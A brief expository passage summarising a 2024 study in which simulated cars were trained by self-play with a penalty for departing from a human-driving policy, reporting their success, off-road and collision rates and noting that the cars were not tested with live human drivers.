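Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the idea to simulated traffic in *Human-Compatible Driving Partners Through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Their cars practised with one another, with a small penalty for departing from a policy learned from human driving. The cars reached their destinations 93% of the time, left the road in 3.5% of cases and collided in 3%. They also drove more like people and did considerably better on proxy measures of coordination with human drivers, especially in highly interactive situations. The study didn't test the cars alongside live human drivers.
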